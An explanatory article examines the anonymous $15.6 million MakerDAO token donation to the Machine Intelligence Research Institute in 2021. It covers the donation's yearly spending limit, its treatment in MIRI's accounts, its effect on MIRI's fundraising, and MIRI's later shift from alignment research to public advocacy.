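# The anonymous $15.6 million MakerDAO token gift to MIRI in 2021

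## The gift, its terms and its announcement

In May 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, announced the largest donation in its history. An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given it 3,001 MKR, the governance token of the Ethereum-based project MakerDAO, and MIRI had sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed MIRI to spend at most $2.5 million of this money a year from 2021 to 2024, with the rest available in 2025. Nearly all public information about the gift comes from MIRI, in a short blog post, a few sentences in a newsletter, some lines on its website, and its audited accounts.

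### MIRI before the gift

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its 2019 fundraiser, the last before the gift, MIRI asked for $1 million and described itself as a computer science and mathematics group trying to learn how to "aim" future general-purpose AI systems at known goals.

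Much of MIRI's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and another $3.75 million over three years in October 2017. In May 2020 MIRI (2020) announced a further $7,703,750 from Open Philanthropy over two years, the largest grant MIRI had received up to then. Open Philanthropy had planned that grant in partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but later dropped the partnership.

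The other large source was cryptocurrency, which was erratic. It made up about 42 percent of the $5,849,500 that MIRI raised in 2017, a year that ended in a market high, according to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018). Prices fell in 2018, and cryptocurrency's share dropped to 23 percent of just over $5.1 million, according to *2018 in review* (2019). MIRI spent a little more than $3.75 million in 2018. The 2021 gift would have covered four years of spending at that rate, and it exceeded MIRI's combined fundraising for 2017 and 2018.

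### Tokens instead of cash

MakerDAO issues Dai, a stablecoin, which is a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value, in this case one US dollar. Users lock up other cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow newly issued Dai against it for a fee. CoinGecko's *MKR Price* says that MKR holders vote on the system's rules, such as which assets count as collateral and how high the fees are, and that they also bear its losses. If the system's debts exceed its surplus, the software creates and sells new MKR, which dilutes existing holders. When there is a surplus, the software buys back MKR and destroys it. MKR is therefore economically closer to shares in a volatile lending business than to money.

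US taxpayers can owe less tax if they donate a token that has risen in value instead of selling it and donating the cash, because the IRS treats cryptocurrency as property. Suppose someone bought a token for $500 and it is now worth $5,000. If they sell it first, they have a taxable gain of $4,500. If they donate the token, they have no taxable gain, and they can generally deduct the full $5,000 if they have held it for more than a year. (For a token held a year or less, the deduction is the purchase price or the market value, whichever is lower.) The charity can then sell the token itself. Early buyers of MKR could benefit considerably, since its price rose from $23 in January 2017 to $584 by the beginning of 2021, according to CoinTracking's *Maker (MKR)*. Whether taxes played any part in this donor's choice is unknown.

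### The sale and the yearly limit

MIRI announced the gift on 13 May 2021 in a post titled *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*. The post first presented the gift as income spread over five years, then explained that MIRI had already received and sold all the tokens. The only condition MIRI mentioned was that it could spend at most $2.5 million of the gift in each calendar year from 2021 through 2024, with the remaining $5,592,829 becoming available in 2025. MIRI compared the arrangement to a multi-year grant in its May 2021 newsletter.

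The proceeds come to about $5,196 per token. MIRI did not give the day of the sale, but the price history narrows the date slightly. P2P.Army's monthly series lists MKR at $4,345 for May 2021. These appear to be start-of-month prices, since the January figures are close to CoinTracking's year-end closes. MKR then rose to an all-time high of $6,292 on 3 May, according to DefiLlama's *Maker (MKR)*. MIRI sold at about 17 percent below that peak and at nearly nine times the 1 January price.

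MKR was far below the sale price on every later date listed here. The year-end prices come from CoinTracking. The April 2024 price is the highest monthly figure P2P.Army gives between January 2022 and September 2025. The last price comes from Baselight's *MKR Closes at a 90-Day High of $1,987* (2026).

| Date | Price of one MKR | Value of 3,001 MKR |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's sale, by 13 May 2021 | $5,196 | $15.59 million |
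| End of 2021 | $2,343 | $7.03 million |
| End of 2022 | $508 | $1.52 million |
| End of 2023 | $1,724 | $5.17 million |
| Start of April 2024 | $3,931 | $11.80 million |
| End of 2024 | $1,495 | $4.49 million |
| Late December 2025 | $1,589 | $4.77 million |
| 23 April 2026 | $1,987 | $5.96 million |

By the end of 2022 the whole holding would have been worth less than one year's spending allowance of $2.5 million. A more realistic comparison assumes that MIRI sold tokens only as it was allowed to spend the proceeds. If it had sold about 481 MKR (the number that brought in $2.5 million at the actual sale price) at the end of each year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining 1,076 or so at the end of 2025, it would have received roughly $4.6 million in all. By that comparison, selling at once brought in about $11 million more, before any interest on the cash.

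MIRI could not have known this in May 2021, when MKR had just multiplied in value within months. But the donor's limit and MIRI's salaries were both in dollars, so holding the tokens would have meant a large bet on one lending project with money MIRI needed for payroll.

The most recent prices also overstate the value of the alternative. MakerDAO, since renamed Sky, has replaced MKR with a new governance token, SKY, at 24,000 SKY per MKR, and since September 2025 it has charged holders who convert late a slowly rising penalty. CoinGecko lists only about 82,700 remaining MKR and about $220,000 in daily trading volume, so a seller of 3,001 MKR could hardly count on getting the quoted price.

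### Buterin's ether

MIRI announced a second gift in the same post. On 12 May, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, had sent it 1,050 ETH (ether, Ethereum's own currency), worth $4,378,159. The gift came as a surprise, and MIRI stated no time limit on it. This dollar figure is MIRI's valuation of the ether, at about $4,170 per coin, whereas the MKR figure is what MIRI received from a sale.

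Buterin was giving away a windfall. In August 2020 the pseudonymous creator of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency or "meme coin," had given him half of all the coins, on the theory that the coin would thrive as long as he did not sell. He also held other meme coins. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* that he transferred more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, together with other meme coins, to the India Covid Crypto Relief Fund. The coins were worth an estimated $1.2 billion, and he added 500 ETH worth about $1.8 million. The price of Shiba Inu fell 33 percent after the donation. The head of the exchange Crypto.com told McGregor and colleagues that the fund would probably realize much less than the estimate, because the market was too thin to absorb so many coins.

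He also sold meme coins for 15,719 ETH, about $63 million, and then sent more than 16,000 ETH to charities. According to Fight Aging!'s *Vitalik Buterin Donates More than $2 Million to the Methuselah Foundation*, he gave 13,292 ETH to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and 1,000 ETH plus meme coins worth $215,000 to the Methuselah Foundation, which works on extending healthy life. GiveWell's share was worth about $55 million at the price MIRI used. MIRI's 1,050 ETH was between 6 and 7 percent of the ether he gave away in this round.

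Nothing in MIRI's statements or in the coverage of Buterin's donations connects his decision with the anonymous donor's. The gifts look like a pair mainly because MIRI announced them together. The state of the market seems enough to explain the timing. MKR had peaked ten days before the announcement, and MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) notes that donors with ties to cryptocurrency have historically given the institute substantial support in boom years. The same thing had happened in 2017, when Buterin gave $763,970 in ether at the end of the campaign described in MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018). Two-thirds of the money that month arrived as cryptocurrency.

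### The donor's earlier giving

MIRI has described the MKR donor as a long-time supporter and cryptocurrency investor but has not published a name. MIRI said in the announcement that the same person had given it $1.01 million in ETH in 2017.

MIRI's own website contradicts this. The list of largest contributors on its *Transparency and Financials* page ranks first an anonymous Ethereum investor who gave "in 2018 and 2021." Further down, it lists "a different anonymous Ethereum cryptocurrency investor in 2017." The page already had this wording in November 2024.

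Older posts show that there were two different Ethereum investors. MIRI's *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017) reported a surprise $1.01 million donation from an Ethereum investor on 30 May of that year. In September 2018, MIRI (2018) thanked "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2," based in Canada, for $1.02 million, and mentioned the 2017 gift separately in the same sentence. The second donation passed through a fund that the charity Rethink Charity Forward had recently set up for MIRI's Canadian supporters. *Donor Briefing 06/2018* (2018), from its parent organization, Rethink Charity, lists the transfer as a donation of 1.35 million Canadian dollars, about the same sum at the exchange rate of the time.

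The posts don't establish which of the two donors gave again in 2021. One reason to trust the announcement is that MIRI wrote it when the gift was new and specified the amount, currency and year. However, the transparency page distinguishes between several anonymous investors, and its use of the word "different" suggests that somebody checked. That perhaps makes the Canadian donor of 2018 slightly more likely, but gifts of $1.01 million and $1.02 million from anonymous Ethereum investors are easy to confuse, so either source could be wrong. MIRI has left both statements in place.

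In both versions, the earlier gift was about $1 million and the donor probably gave from outside the United States. MIRI counted the 2017 donation as international support, and it accounted for most of that year's rise in the international share, from 20 to 42 percent. The US tax deduction may therefore have been of no use to this donor.

### Rank among MIRI's donors

In May 2021 MIRI ranked the MKR gift as the largest contribution it had ever received, followed by Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant and Buterin's ether. Five years later it is still the largest single gift. Moskovitz's $10 million gift in early 2026 is now second. Another anonymous donor gave $2.9 million at about the same time. Adjusting for inflation would widen the MKR gift's lead over Moskovitz's.

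Donors' lifetime totals are much closer. In July 2024, MIRI's *Top Contributors* page listed Open Philanthropy's total as $14,758,050, less than the MKR gift alone. By 30 April 2026, MIRI listed it as $15,925,143, about $332,000 more than the MKR gift. The anonymous donor remains first only because an earlier donation of about $1 million brings their total to about $16.6 million. Buterin's total is $5,411,216, four-fifths of it from his May 2021 gift of ether.

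Moskovitz does not appear by name in either of MIRI's lists. Adding his $10 million to the total for Open Philanthropy, which he largely funds, would give about $25.9 million, well above the anonymous investor's total.

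## How the yearly spending limit worked

The donor's limit split the gift into money MIRI could spend right away and money it owned but could not spend until a later year. US nonprofits report the two amounts separately, so readers can follow the gift through MIRI's accounts long after 2021.

### Accounting for a time restriction

A nonprofit's net assets are what it owns minus what it owes. MIRI reports them in two classes, without donor restrictions and with them. Management and the board can use the unrestricted assets for anything that serves the organization's purpose. For restricted assets, the donor may limit what they are used for, such as a particular project, or when they can be used, as with the MKR gift.

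Under the policies in MIRI's *Independent Auditor’s Report* for 2023, MIRI records a restricted donation in full when it receives it, even if it can't spend the money for years. When the date set by the donor arrives, MIRI moves the money from restricted to unrestricted net assets. This transfer, called a release, doesn't change total revenue because it adds to one class the same amount it subtracts from the other. If a restriction ends in the same year that the donation arrives, MIRI records the donation directly as unrestricted. The first $2.5 million of the MKR gift, which MIRI could spend in 2021, therefore probably went straight into unrestricted net assets.

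MIRI therefore reported a large surplus in 2021 and a deficit in each of the next four years. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* collects MIRI's Form 990s, the public returns that US tax-exempt organizations file each year. In 2021 MIRI had revenue of $25,558,423 and expenses of $6,805,494, a surplus of almost $18.8 million. That revenue included all five years of the MKR gift, as well as Buterin's ether. From 2022 on, the gift added nothing to revenue, although MIRI was spending it. MIRI's audited accounts show deficits of $5.9 million in 2022, $4.1 million in 2023, $4.4 million in 2024 and $3.1 million in 2025. These total about $17.4 million, less than the 2021 surplus.

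MIRI's finances in a single later year can look worse than they were. Siviq's *Machine Intelligence Research*, a profile on a website that scores nonprofits from their tax returns, gives MIRI a net margin of −324 percent for 2024, in the bottom percentile of similar organizations. Counting that year's $2.5 million release as revenue would change the margin to about −61 percent. MIRI was still running down its savings, but much more slowly than the first figure implies.

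The 2022 deficit also includes an investment loss of $2.1 million, mostly on shares that MIRI still held. Form 990 leaves out such unrealized losses, so MIRI's return for that year shows a deficit of only $3.4 million.

In 2025 the effect was the opposite. The last part of the gift became available, and MIRI moved $6,410,651 from restricted to unrestricted net assets, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025. About $325,000 of this came from other restricted donations. Unrestricted net assets rose from $9.0 million to $12.2 million, even though MIRI spent $3.1 million more than it took in.

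### The release schedule

The table compares what should have remained locked under the announced terms with the time-restricted balance in MIRI's audited accounts.

| End of year | Still locked under the announced terms | Audited time-restricted balance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10,592,829 | $11,085,297 | $492,468 |
| 2023 | $8,092,829 | $8,585,297 | $492,468 |
| 2024 | $5,592,829 | $6,085,297 | $492,468 |
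| 2025 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

MIRI labels these funds only "time restricted" and does not name a donor, but the changes in their balance are enough to identify them. The balance falls by exactly $2.5 million in both 2023 and 2024, then drops to zero in 2025, when the rest became available to MIRI under the donor's terms.

The figures for 2021 fit too, although they are less detailed. MIRI ended that year with $13,968,747 in total donor-restricted net assets. If the schedule had already started, $13,585,297 of this was the locked part of the gift, and the remaining $383,450 was other restricted donations. A year later, MIRI held $494,715 in other restricted donations, nearly all for the research project AI Impacts.

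The donor set a cap on yearly spending, which is slightly different from a series of release dates. MIRI didn't specify in its announcement whether it could carry unused allowance over to the next year. This made no difference in practice because MIRI spent more than $5 million in every year of the limit, so it could always attribute $2.5 million of its spending to the gift.

### The $492,468 difference

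From 2022 to 2024, the restricted balance was always $492,468 higher than the announced terms imply. Interest can't explain this, because it would have made the difference grow, and MIRI treated all its investment income as unrestricted in the 2023–2025 accounts. The constant difference suggests that MIRI initially recorded the gift at more than the $15,592,829 it announced.

Adding back the releases for 2021 and 2022 gives a starting value of $16,085,297, or about $5,360 per token. MIRI's policy is to record donated cryptocurrency at its market value on the day of the donation, and to record a gain or loss when it sells. MIRI therefore probably booked the tokens at about $16.09 million and sold them for about 3 percent less. A drop of that size would have been normal for MKR in the spring of 2021, when its price could rise by more than $1,000 in a few days.

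The 2021 Form 990 supports this explanation, since it shows a net loss on asset sales of $495,133, only $2,665 more than the amount in question. Intellispect, another site that republishes data from these returns, lists $20,584,938 in noncash contributions for the year. The MKR at $16.09 million and Buterin's ether at $4.38 million would account for all but $121,482 of that. This is weaker evidence, because MIRI could instead have booked the MKR at its sale price and received $613,950 in other noncash gifts.

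This explanation is an inference. MIRI does not discuss the difference in its accounts for 2023, 2024 or 2025, and a separate donation of $492,468 with a time limit ending in 2025 would look the same in them. But such a close match between that donation and the year's loss on asset sales would be quite a coincidence. The 2021 auditor's report, linked from MIRI's transparency page, is the natural place to look for the value at which MIRI recorded the tokens.

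If the inference is right, MIRI charged the loss on the sale to its unrestricted funds in 2021, and its restricted balance stayed about half a million dollars too high until 2025. Until then, MIRI could have spent slightly more than its stated unrestricted balance.

### Whether the limit held spending back

The limit would have constrained MIRI only if it had wanted to spend more in a year than $2.5 million plus its other money. The next table gives figures for checking this. Expenses for 2021 come from Form 990 and those for later years from the audited accounts. The last column shows the unrestricted balance at the end of each year divided by the following year's expenses.

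| Year | Expenses | $2.5 million as a share of expenses | Unrestricted net assets at year-end | Years of spending covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.81 million | 37% | $15.64 million | 2.9 |
| 2022 | $5.36 million | 47% | $12.18 million | 1.7 |
| 2023 | $7.08 million | 35% | $10.65 million | 1.6 |
| 2024 | $6.48 million | 39% | $8.99 million | 1.2 |

(The 2023 figure is the revised one in MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2024. MIRI had originally reported $7.10 million, but it later subtracted $23,556 in investment fees from investment income instead of counting them as expenses.)

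At the end of every year, MIRI had enough unrestricted money to cover all of the next year's spending, even without new donations or a further release from the gift. The limit did not restrict MIRI at the rate it chose to spend.

Each year-end balance is also roughly how much more MIRI could have spent by that date without breaking the donor's terms. The smallest was $9.0 million, at the end of 2024, so over the four years MIRI could have spent about $9.0 million more than the $25.7 million it did spend, an increase of 35 percent. That would have used up its unrestricted reserves just as the last $5.6 million of the gift became available.

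MIRI's own measure of its available money is stricter. At the end of 2024, it counted $8,719,652 as available within one year. That figure excluded all donor-restricted funds, even the $6.1 million of time-restricted money that MIRI would be free to use in 2025. Most of its wealth was in shares and only $2.2 million was in cash, but it could sell shares when it needed to. It sold $5.7 million of investments in 2025.

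MIRI's unrestricted funds covered almost three years of spending at the end of 2021, but only about 14 months at the end of 2024. If the donor had extended the same limit for several more years, it might well have started to affect MIRI's spending.

MIRI's falling spending also suggests that the limit wasn't binding. It spent $7.7 million in 2020, $6.8 million in 2021 and $5.4 million in 2022, and it seems to have been cutting back for its own reasons. More than half of the second drop came from office costs, which fell from $1.07 million to $0.27 million according to MIRI's tax returns. In its 2024 end-of-year update, MIRI also mentioned that it had "scaled-back alignment research ambitions" in 2021 and 2022, while it reconsidered its strategy.

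The limit may still have influenced how much MIRI chose to spend. If the whole gift had been unrestricted, MIRI would have ended 2021 with about $28.7 million it could use freely, and its managers might have planned a larger organization, though there is no direct evidence that they would have. An ordinary policy of keeping two years of expenses in reserve would have had a similar effect at first. The limit restricted $13.1 million at the end of 2021, and MIRI's expenses over the next two years came to $12.4 million.

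### The case for and against such limits

The donor's reasons are not public, and MIRI gave none when it announced the gift. The arguments below apply to spending limits in general, with MIRI's figures as an example.

The main argument for a limit is that it keeps an organization from growing too fast on a single windfall. The MKR gift was more than twice MIRI's yearly expenses, about three-quarters of which went to salaries, benefits and payroll taxes in 2022. A charity that hires enough staff to spend such a gift in two years then has to raise the same amount again or lay people off. At $2.5 million a year, the gift could cover around 60 percent of MIRI's 2022 staff costs for four years, leaving $5.6 million to ease the transition afterward.

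A donor who wants slow spending could instead pay in yearly installments. The donor could then stop paying if the work disappointed them, but the charity would be unsure of its income. That income would also depend on the donor's wealth, a real risk here given how far MKR later fell. By giving everything at once, this donor gave up a lot of leverage and gave MIRI much more certainty than a promise would have.

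The case against a limit is strongest in a field that changes quickly. The donor fixed the schedule in 2021 and reserved more than a third of the money for 2025 or later. Under the announced terms, MIRI could not have spent that money earlier, even if 2022 or 2023 had turned out to be the most useful time to act. This is a serious concern for an organization that thinks the danger it works on could arrive soon. MIRI wrote in 2026 that both its strategy and the world had changed significantly since 2019.

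Two features of the gift made the yearly limit less of a drawback. As far as MIRI has said, the donor restricted only the timing, so MIRI could still use the money when its plans changed. MIRI could also invest the locked money and spend the returns freely. From 2022 through 2025, it earned about $2.6 million on all its investments and cash, net of its 2022 loss, although its accounts do not show how much came from the gift.

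A more general objection is that managers usually know better than a donor when their organization needs money. A limit is unnecessary if they are cautious and gets in the way if they face an emergency. MIRI apparently did not need an outside rule to keep it from spending the windfall quickly, since it left millions of dollars in unrestricted funds unspent. But the donor could not have been sure of that in 2021, when MIRI had just spent $7.7 million in a year, more than twice as much as in 2018.

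## What the gift did to MIRI's fundraising

MIRI held a fundraiser in December 2019 and did not hold another until December 2025. The MKR gift arrived in the second year of that gap, after MIRI had already skipped a campaign. The gift is the largest single reason the gap lasted so long.

### Six years without a campaign

MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 of its $1 million goal from just over 259 donors, according to *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020), and MIRI began 2020 with enough cash for 1.2 to 1.4 years.

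MIRI planned another fundraiser for the end of 2020 but called it off in its *November 2020 Newsletter* (2020). A month later, it gave two reasons in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). Its research program was in transition, and it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors. It had also received strong support that year: $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a grantmaker that supports work on long-term risks, and about $1.1 million from all other donors. MIRI announced the MKR gift five months after this explanation. It was therefore willing to skip a fundraiser before announcing the gift, when its net assets were $9.6 million at the end of 2020, about 17 months of spending at the 2021 rate.

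In November 2021, MIRI (2021) again announced that it would hold no formal fundraiser, though it would take part in Giving Tuesday and other matching schemes. According to its year-end update (MIRI, 2024), it planned to resume formal fundraisers in 2024 but dropped the idea when it found that it had just over two years of reserves.

That update attributed the long gap to "major support we received in 2020 and 2021" and to MIRI's scaled-back research ambitions. When MIRI (2025) opened a new campaign, it cited only the support. Neither post singled out the MKR gift.

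### How much each factor contributed

The table gives a rough size for each explanation, up to the end of 2024.

| Factor | Approximate contribution to MIRI's funds |
|---|---|
| The MKR gift | $15.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant | $7.7 million |
| Spending below the 2020 level, 2021–2024 | $5.1 million |
| Buterin's ether | $4.4 million |
| Investment results, 2022–2024 | $0.8 million |

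If MIRI would otherwise have kept spending $7.7 million a year, as the third row assumes, lower spending did more for its finances than Buterin's gift did. However, part of the saving came in 2021, when MIRI already had the new money.

MIRI's investments gained $1.5 million in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024, but the 2022 loss cancelled most of this. The returns still affected the timing of the next fundraiser. Earlier in 2024, MIRI had expected to have less than two years of reserves by December. It did better than that, which it attributed to a strong market and lower expenses than expected.

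MIRI underestimated its expenses. It projected $5.6 million for 2024 and at most $7 million for 2025, but its audited expenses were $6.5 million and $7.7 million. (Some of the 2024 difference may be spending by AI Impacts, whose money passes through MIRI's accounts.) MIRI's net assets at the end of 2024 equaled almost exactly two years of spending at the 2025 rate. With slightly more accurate forecasts, it might have gone ahead with the 2024 campaign.

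### An estimate without the gift

Subtracting the gift from MIRI's total net assets at the end of each year gives a simple estimate of the gift's effect, assuming spending and all other donations would have been the same. The next table shows the results for the MKR gift and, separately, for Buterin's. The last column approximates MIRI's reserve target by showing its expenses over the following two years, using its median budget of $8 million a year for 2026 and 2027.

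| End of year | Actual net assets | Without the MKR gift | Without Buterin's ether | Next two years' spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $29.6 million | $14.0 million | $25.2 million | $12.4 million |
| 2022 | $23.8 million | $8.2 million | $19.4 million | $13.6 million |
| 2023 | $19.7 million | $4.1 million | $15.3 million | $14.1 million |
| 2024 | $15.2 million | −$0.4 million | $10.9 million | $15.7 million |
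| 2025 | $12.4 million | −$3.2 million | $8.0 million | $16.0 million |

Without the MKR gift, MIRI would have fallen below two years of reserves by the end of 2022 and run out of money during 2024. At the end of 2022, it would have had enough for about 14 months, roughly the same as at the start of 2020, when it had just held a fundraiser. MIRI would probably have held a fundraiser in the winter of 2022, and by the winter of 2023 it would have had almost no choice but to hold one.

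Buterin's gift made much less difference. Without it, MIRI would still have had more than two years of reserves at the end of 2023 and about $8.0 million at the end of 2025. MIRI would probably have held its fundraiser in 2024, as planned, instead of a year later. With neither gift, it would have run out of money during 2023.

The estimate leaves out investment returns on the gift, so it understates the gift's importance. Through 2024, MIRI covered its deficits from cash, which fell from $17.2 million at the start of 2022 to $2.2 million, while its investments grew to $12.6 million. Without the gift, MIRI would have had to start selling shares in 2022 and missed much of the market's rise over the next two years. It would then have run out of money somewhat earlier in 2024 than estimated.

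Without the gift, MIRI would have asked for money sooner, cut spending, or both, and some donors would have responded. The negative figures therefore measure how much MIRI would have had to raise or save. To end 2025 with the $12.4 million it actually had, it would have needed to raise or save the full $15.6 million over about four years. Its campaigns from 2017 to 2019 raised about $4 million in total.

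### Why contributions fell

MIRI's tax returns, collected by ProPublica, show contributions of $25.8 million in 2021, $1.6 million in 2022, $1.2 million in 2023 and $0.6 million in 2024. The two cryptocurrency gifts made up about four-fifths of the 2021 figure, so their absence accounts for most of the drop in 2022. Other contributions in 2021 came to between $5.3 million and $5.8 million, depending on the value MIRI recorded for the MKR. That was normal for MIRI, which had received between $4.5 million and $7.6 million in each of the previous four years.

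The later figures, by contrast, overstate the support for MIRI's own work. Donors restricted $921,000 of the 2023 total to particular purposes, apparently mostly AI Impacts, and $310,000 of the 2024 total. In each of those years, MIRI received less than $290,000 in unrestricted donations, about 4 percent of its expenses.

Donors may have held back because MIRI already had plenty of money. Little direct evidence supports this, but it is plausible, because MIRI had published the size of the gift and a donor choosing between charities would have had good reason to pick one with less money. Even before the gift, when MIRI tried to explain its poor 2019 fundraising result, it suggested that some donors might see diminishing returns in a larger organization.

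There is better evidence that donors gave little because MIRI didn't ask. In a comment on the 2024 update, a member of MIRI's communications team told a reader that it was reasonable for donors to wait for "a proper call for funds next year." MIRI recorded only $22,430 in fundraising expenses in 2024. When it asked for donations in December 2025, individual supporters gave $1.8 million in a month, more than six times the unrestricted donations of all of 2024. However, the campaign offered matching money and followed a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, so the request alone doesn't explain the increase.

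Spending less on fundraising seems to have made little difference to donations. MIRI spent $158,442 on fundraising in 2023, seven times as much as in 2024, but unrestricted donations were about the same in both years.

A third possibility is MIRI's change of direction from technical research toward public communication and policy. In 2024 it said it did not know how many of its 2019 funders would support the new work, but the 2025 campaign suggests that many would. Returning donors gave about $1.1 million, more than all donors gave in either the 2018 or the 2019 campaign. Secrecy may have been a bigger obstacle than the change of direction. MIRI had stopped publishing most of its research by default, and before 2020 several donors had told it that they disagreed with this policy or could not judge its work without more publications.

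Contributions from individuals were falling before the 2021 gift. MIRI's year-end campaigns brought in $2.5 million in 2017, about $950,000 in 2018 and $601,120 in 2019. MIRI thought the cryptocurrency market was partly responsible. After prices fell, holders of cryptocurrency provided only about 6 percent of the 2018 total, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). In 2019, some donors said they were waiting for the price of ether to rise.

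The market probably also contributed to the drop in 2022, when the price of MKR collapsed. It is a weaker explanation for 2024, because MKR had recovered strongly by that April and MIRI still recorded only $9,998 in donated cryptocurrency for the year. Donors could have sold their coins first and given cash, but total cash donations were small too. These donors apparently did not return when prices rose, while MIRI wasn't seeking donations.

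### Open Philanthropy after 2020

The loss of Open Philanthropy's funding may account for more of the decline than all the small donors combined. In 2017 Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's annual budget. When it described its two-year grant of 2020, it said that it saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, and that a committee's combined judgments had set the amount.

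No renewal seems to have followed when that grant ended. In July 2022, the EA Forum's page on MIRI put Open Philanthropy's total at over $14.7 million, and the newest grant it cited was from April 2020. The total on MIRI's own list of contributors was almost the same two years later, so Open Philanthropy probably gave it little or nothing in between. A later grant went through MIRI but was for AI Impacts; Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — General Support (2020)* (2020) records it as $50,000 in November 2020.

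The total on MIRI's list rose by about $1.17 million between July 2024 and April 2026. MIRI doesn't give dates or purposes, so the increase could reflect one or more new grants or a recount of old ones.

If Open Philanthropy had continued to cover half of MIRI's expenses from 2022 through 2025, it would have given about $13.3 million. The MKR gift was slightly larger than that, so in effect it replaced MIRI's main institutional funder for four years. It is unclear whether the gift also caused Open Philanthropy to stop funding MIRI. A grantmaker could reasonably decide that an organization with almost $30 million did not need more. But MIRI had written in December 2020 that its main research project had largely failed, which could have ended the support even without the gift. It is also possible that MIRI never applied.

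### The return to fundraising

By December 2025, MIRI's reserves had fallen enough that it needed donors again. It expected to end the year with $10 million if it raised nothing, and its median budget for 2026 was $8 million. Two years of reserves would take $16 million, so it set a fundraising target of $6 million. SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million in donations. The last part of the MKR gift was released that year, but this did not change the target because MIRI had already counted it in its reserves.

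The campaign had raised only $514,853 before 25 December, less than a third of what it needed for the full match. It raised another $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December. Donations totaled $1,802,437. With the match, the campaign raised $3,402,437, or 57 percent of its target.

MIRI called this the strongest fundraising result in its history. That is true of the total with matching, but donations alone were lower than the $2.5 million of 2017. About 350 people gave, almost the same number as in 2018. Of these, 195 were new donors, who provided 38 percent of the donations, or about $3,500 each. The 155 returning donors gave about $7,200 each. (These averages are rough, because MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person.)

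MIRI again cited the cryptocurrency market, which was down for much of the last quarter of 2025, as a possible reason for lower giving. In the comments on MIRI's fundraising post (MIRI, 2025), one reader asked for a list of outputs and budgets for the last several years, and then for an account of which projects had succeeded and failed. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view, answered that MIRI mainly looks for donors who will fund a range of unusual experiments without a full justification of each one, and that donors who want to buy a specific, known product should give it less. That approach limits how much MIRI can raise from the general public and leaves it more dependent on a few wealthy supporters.

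Two such supporters soon covered the shortfall. In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered $2.9 million to complete the $6 million goal, and shortly afterward Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI credits the second gift to him personally, not to Coefficient Giving, the current name of Open Philanthropy according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

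MIRI wrote that the fundraiser and the two gifts had roughly tripled its reserves, but the accounts suggest a slightly smaller increase. MIRI reported only $2.3 million in contributions and grants for all of 2025, too little to include most of the SFF match, so the match probably belongs to 2026. Adding it and the two new gifts to the $12.4 million in net assets at the end of 2025 gives about $26.9 million before any spending in 2026. That is about 2.7 times the $10 million MIRI had expected to hold without a fundraiser, and not far below its peak of $29.6 million in 2021. It would last more than three years if MIRI spent $8 million a year.

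MIRI had expected to spend much of 2026 raising money because the campaign fell short of its target. The two gifts made that unnecessary.

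## Whether the gift changed MIRI's strategy

When the gift arrived in May 2021, MIRI was a technical research group that had lost confidence in its main line of research. By 2025, when the last of the money became available, it was mainly trying to persuade governments and the public to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans. MIRI did not mention the gift in its main explanation of this change, published in early 2024, so any link between the two is an inference from dates and accounts.

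### From alignment research to public warnings

In 2017 MIRI began several projects, most of them unpublished, on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The central one was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that did not depend on standard machine learning. *2020 updates and strategy* quotes Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, as saying that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in this project to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Part of the trouble was slow progress, since they thought others might build human-level AI before the work succeeded.

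In its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020), MIRI announced that it was scaling back the research. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others moved to new experiments. MIRI had no replacement plan, only a list of possibilities, such as housing several research approaches at once.

The retreat continued after the gift arrived. In its 2021 Form 990, reproduced by Intellispect, MIRI reported that it was "winding down" the research begun in 2017. Some research continued. MIRI's *May 2021 Newsletter* (2021), which reported the gift, led with a new mathematical result by its researcher Scott Garrabrant. The following year's return, also reproduced by Intellispect, mentions a new machine learning team working on an agenda sponsored by Soares. But spending fell to its low of $5.4 million in 2022, and MIRI's leaders were still looking for a plan. They also spent much of these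 two years writing up their views and talking to others working on AI risk.

MIRI began turning to public communication and governance in 2023. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI said it had become even more pessimistic about technical solutions, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum later that year, Chuck Schumer opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

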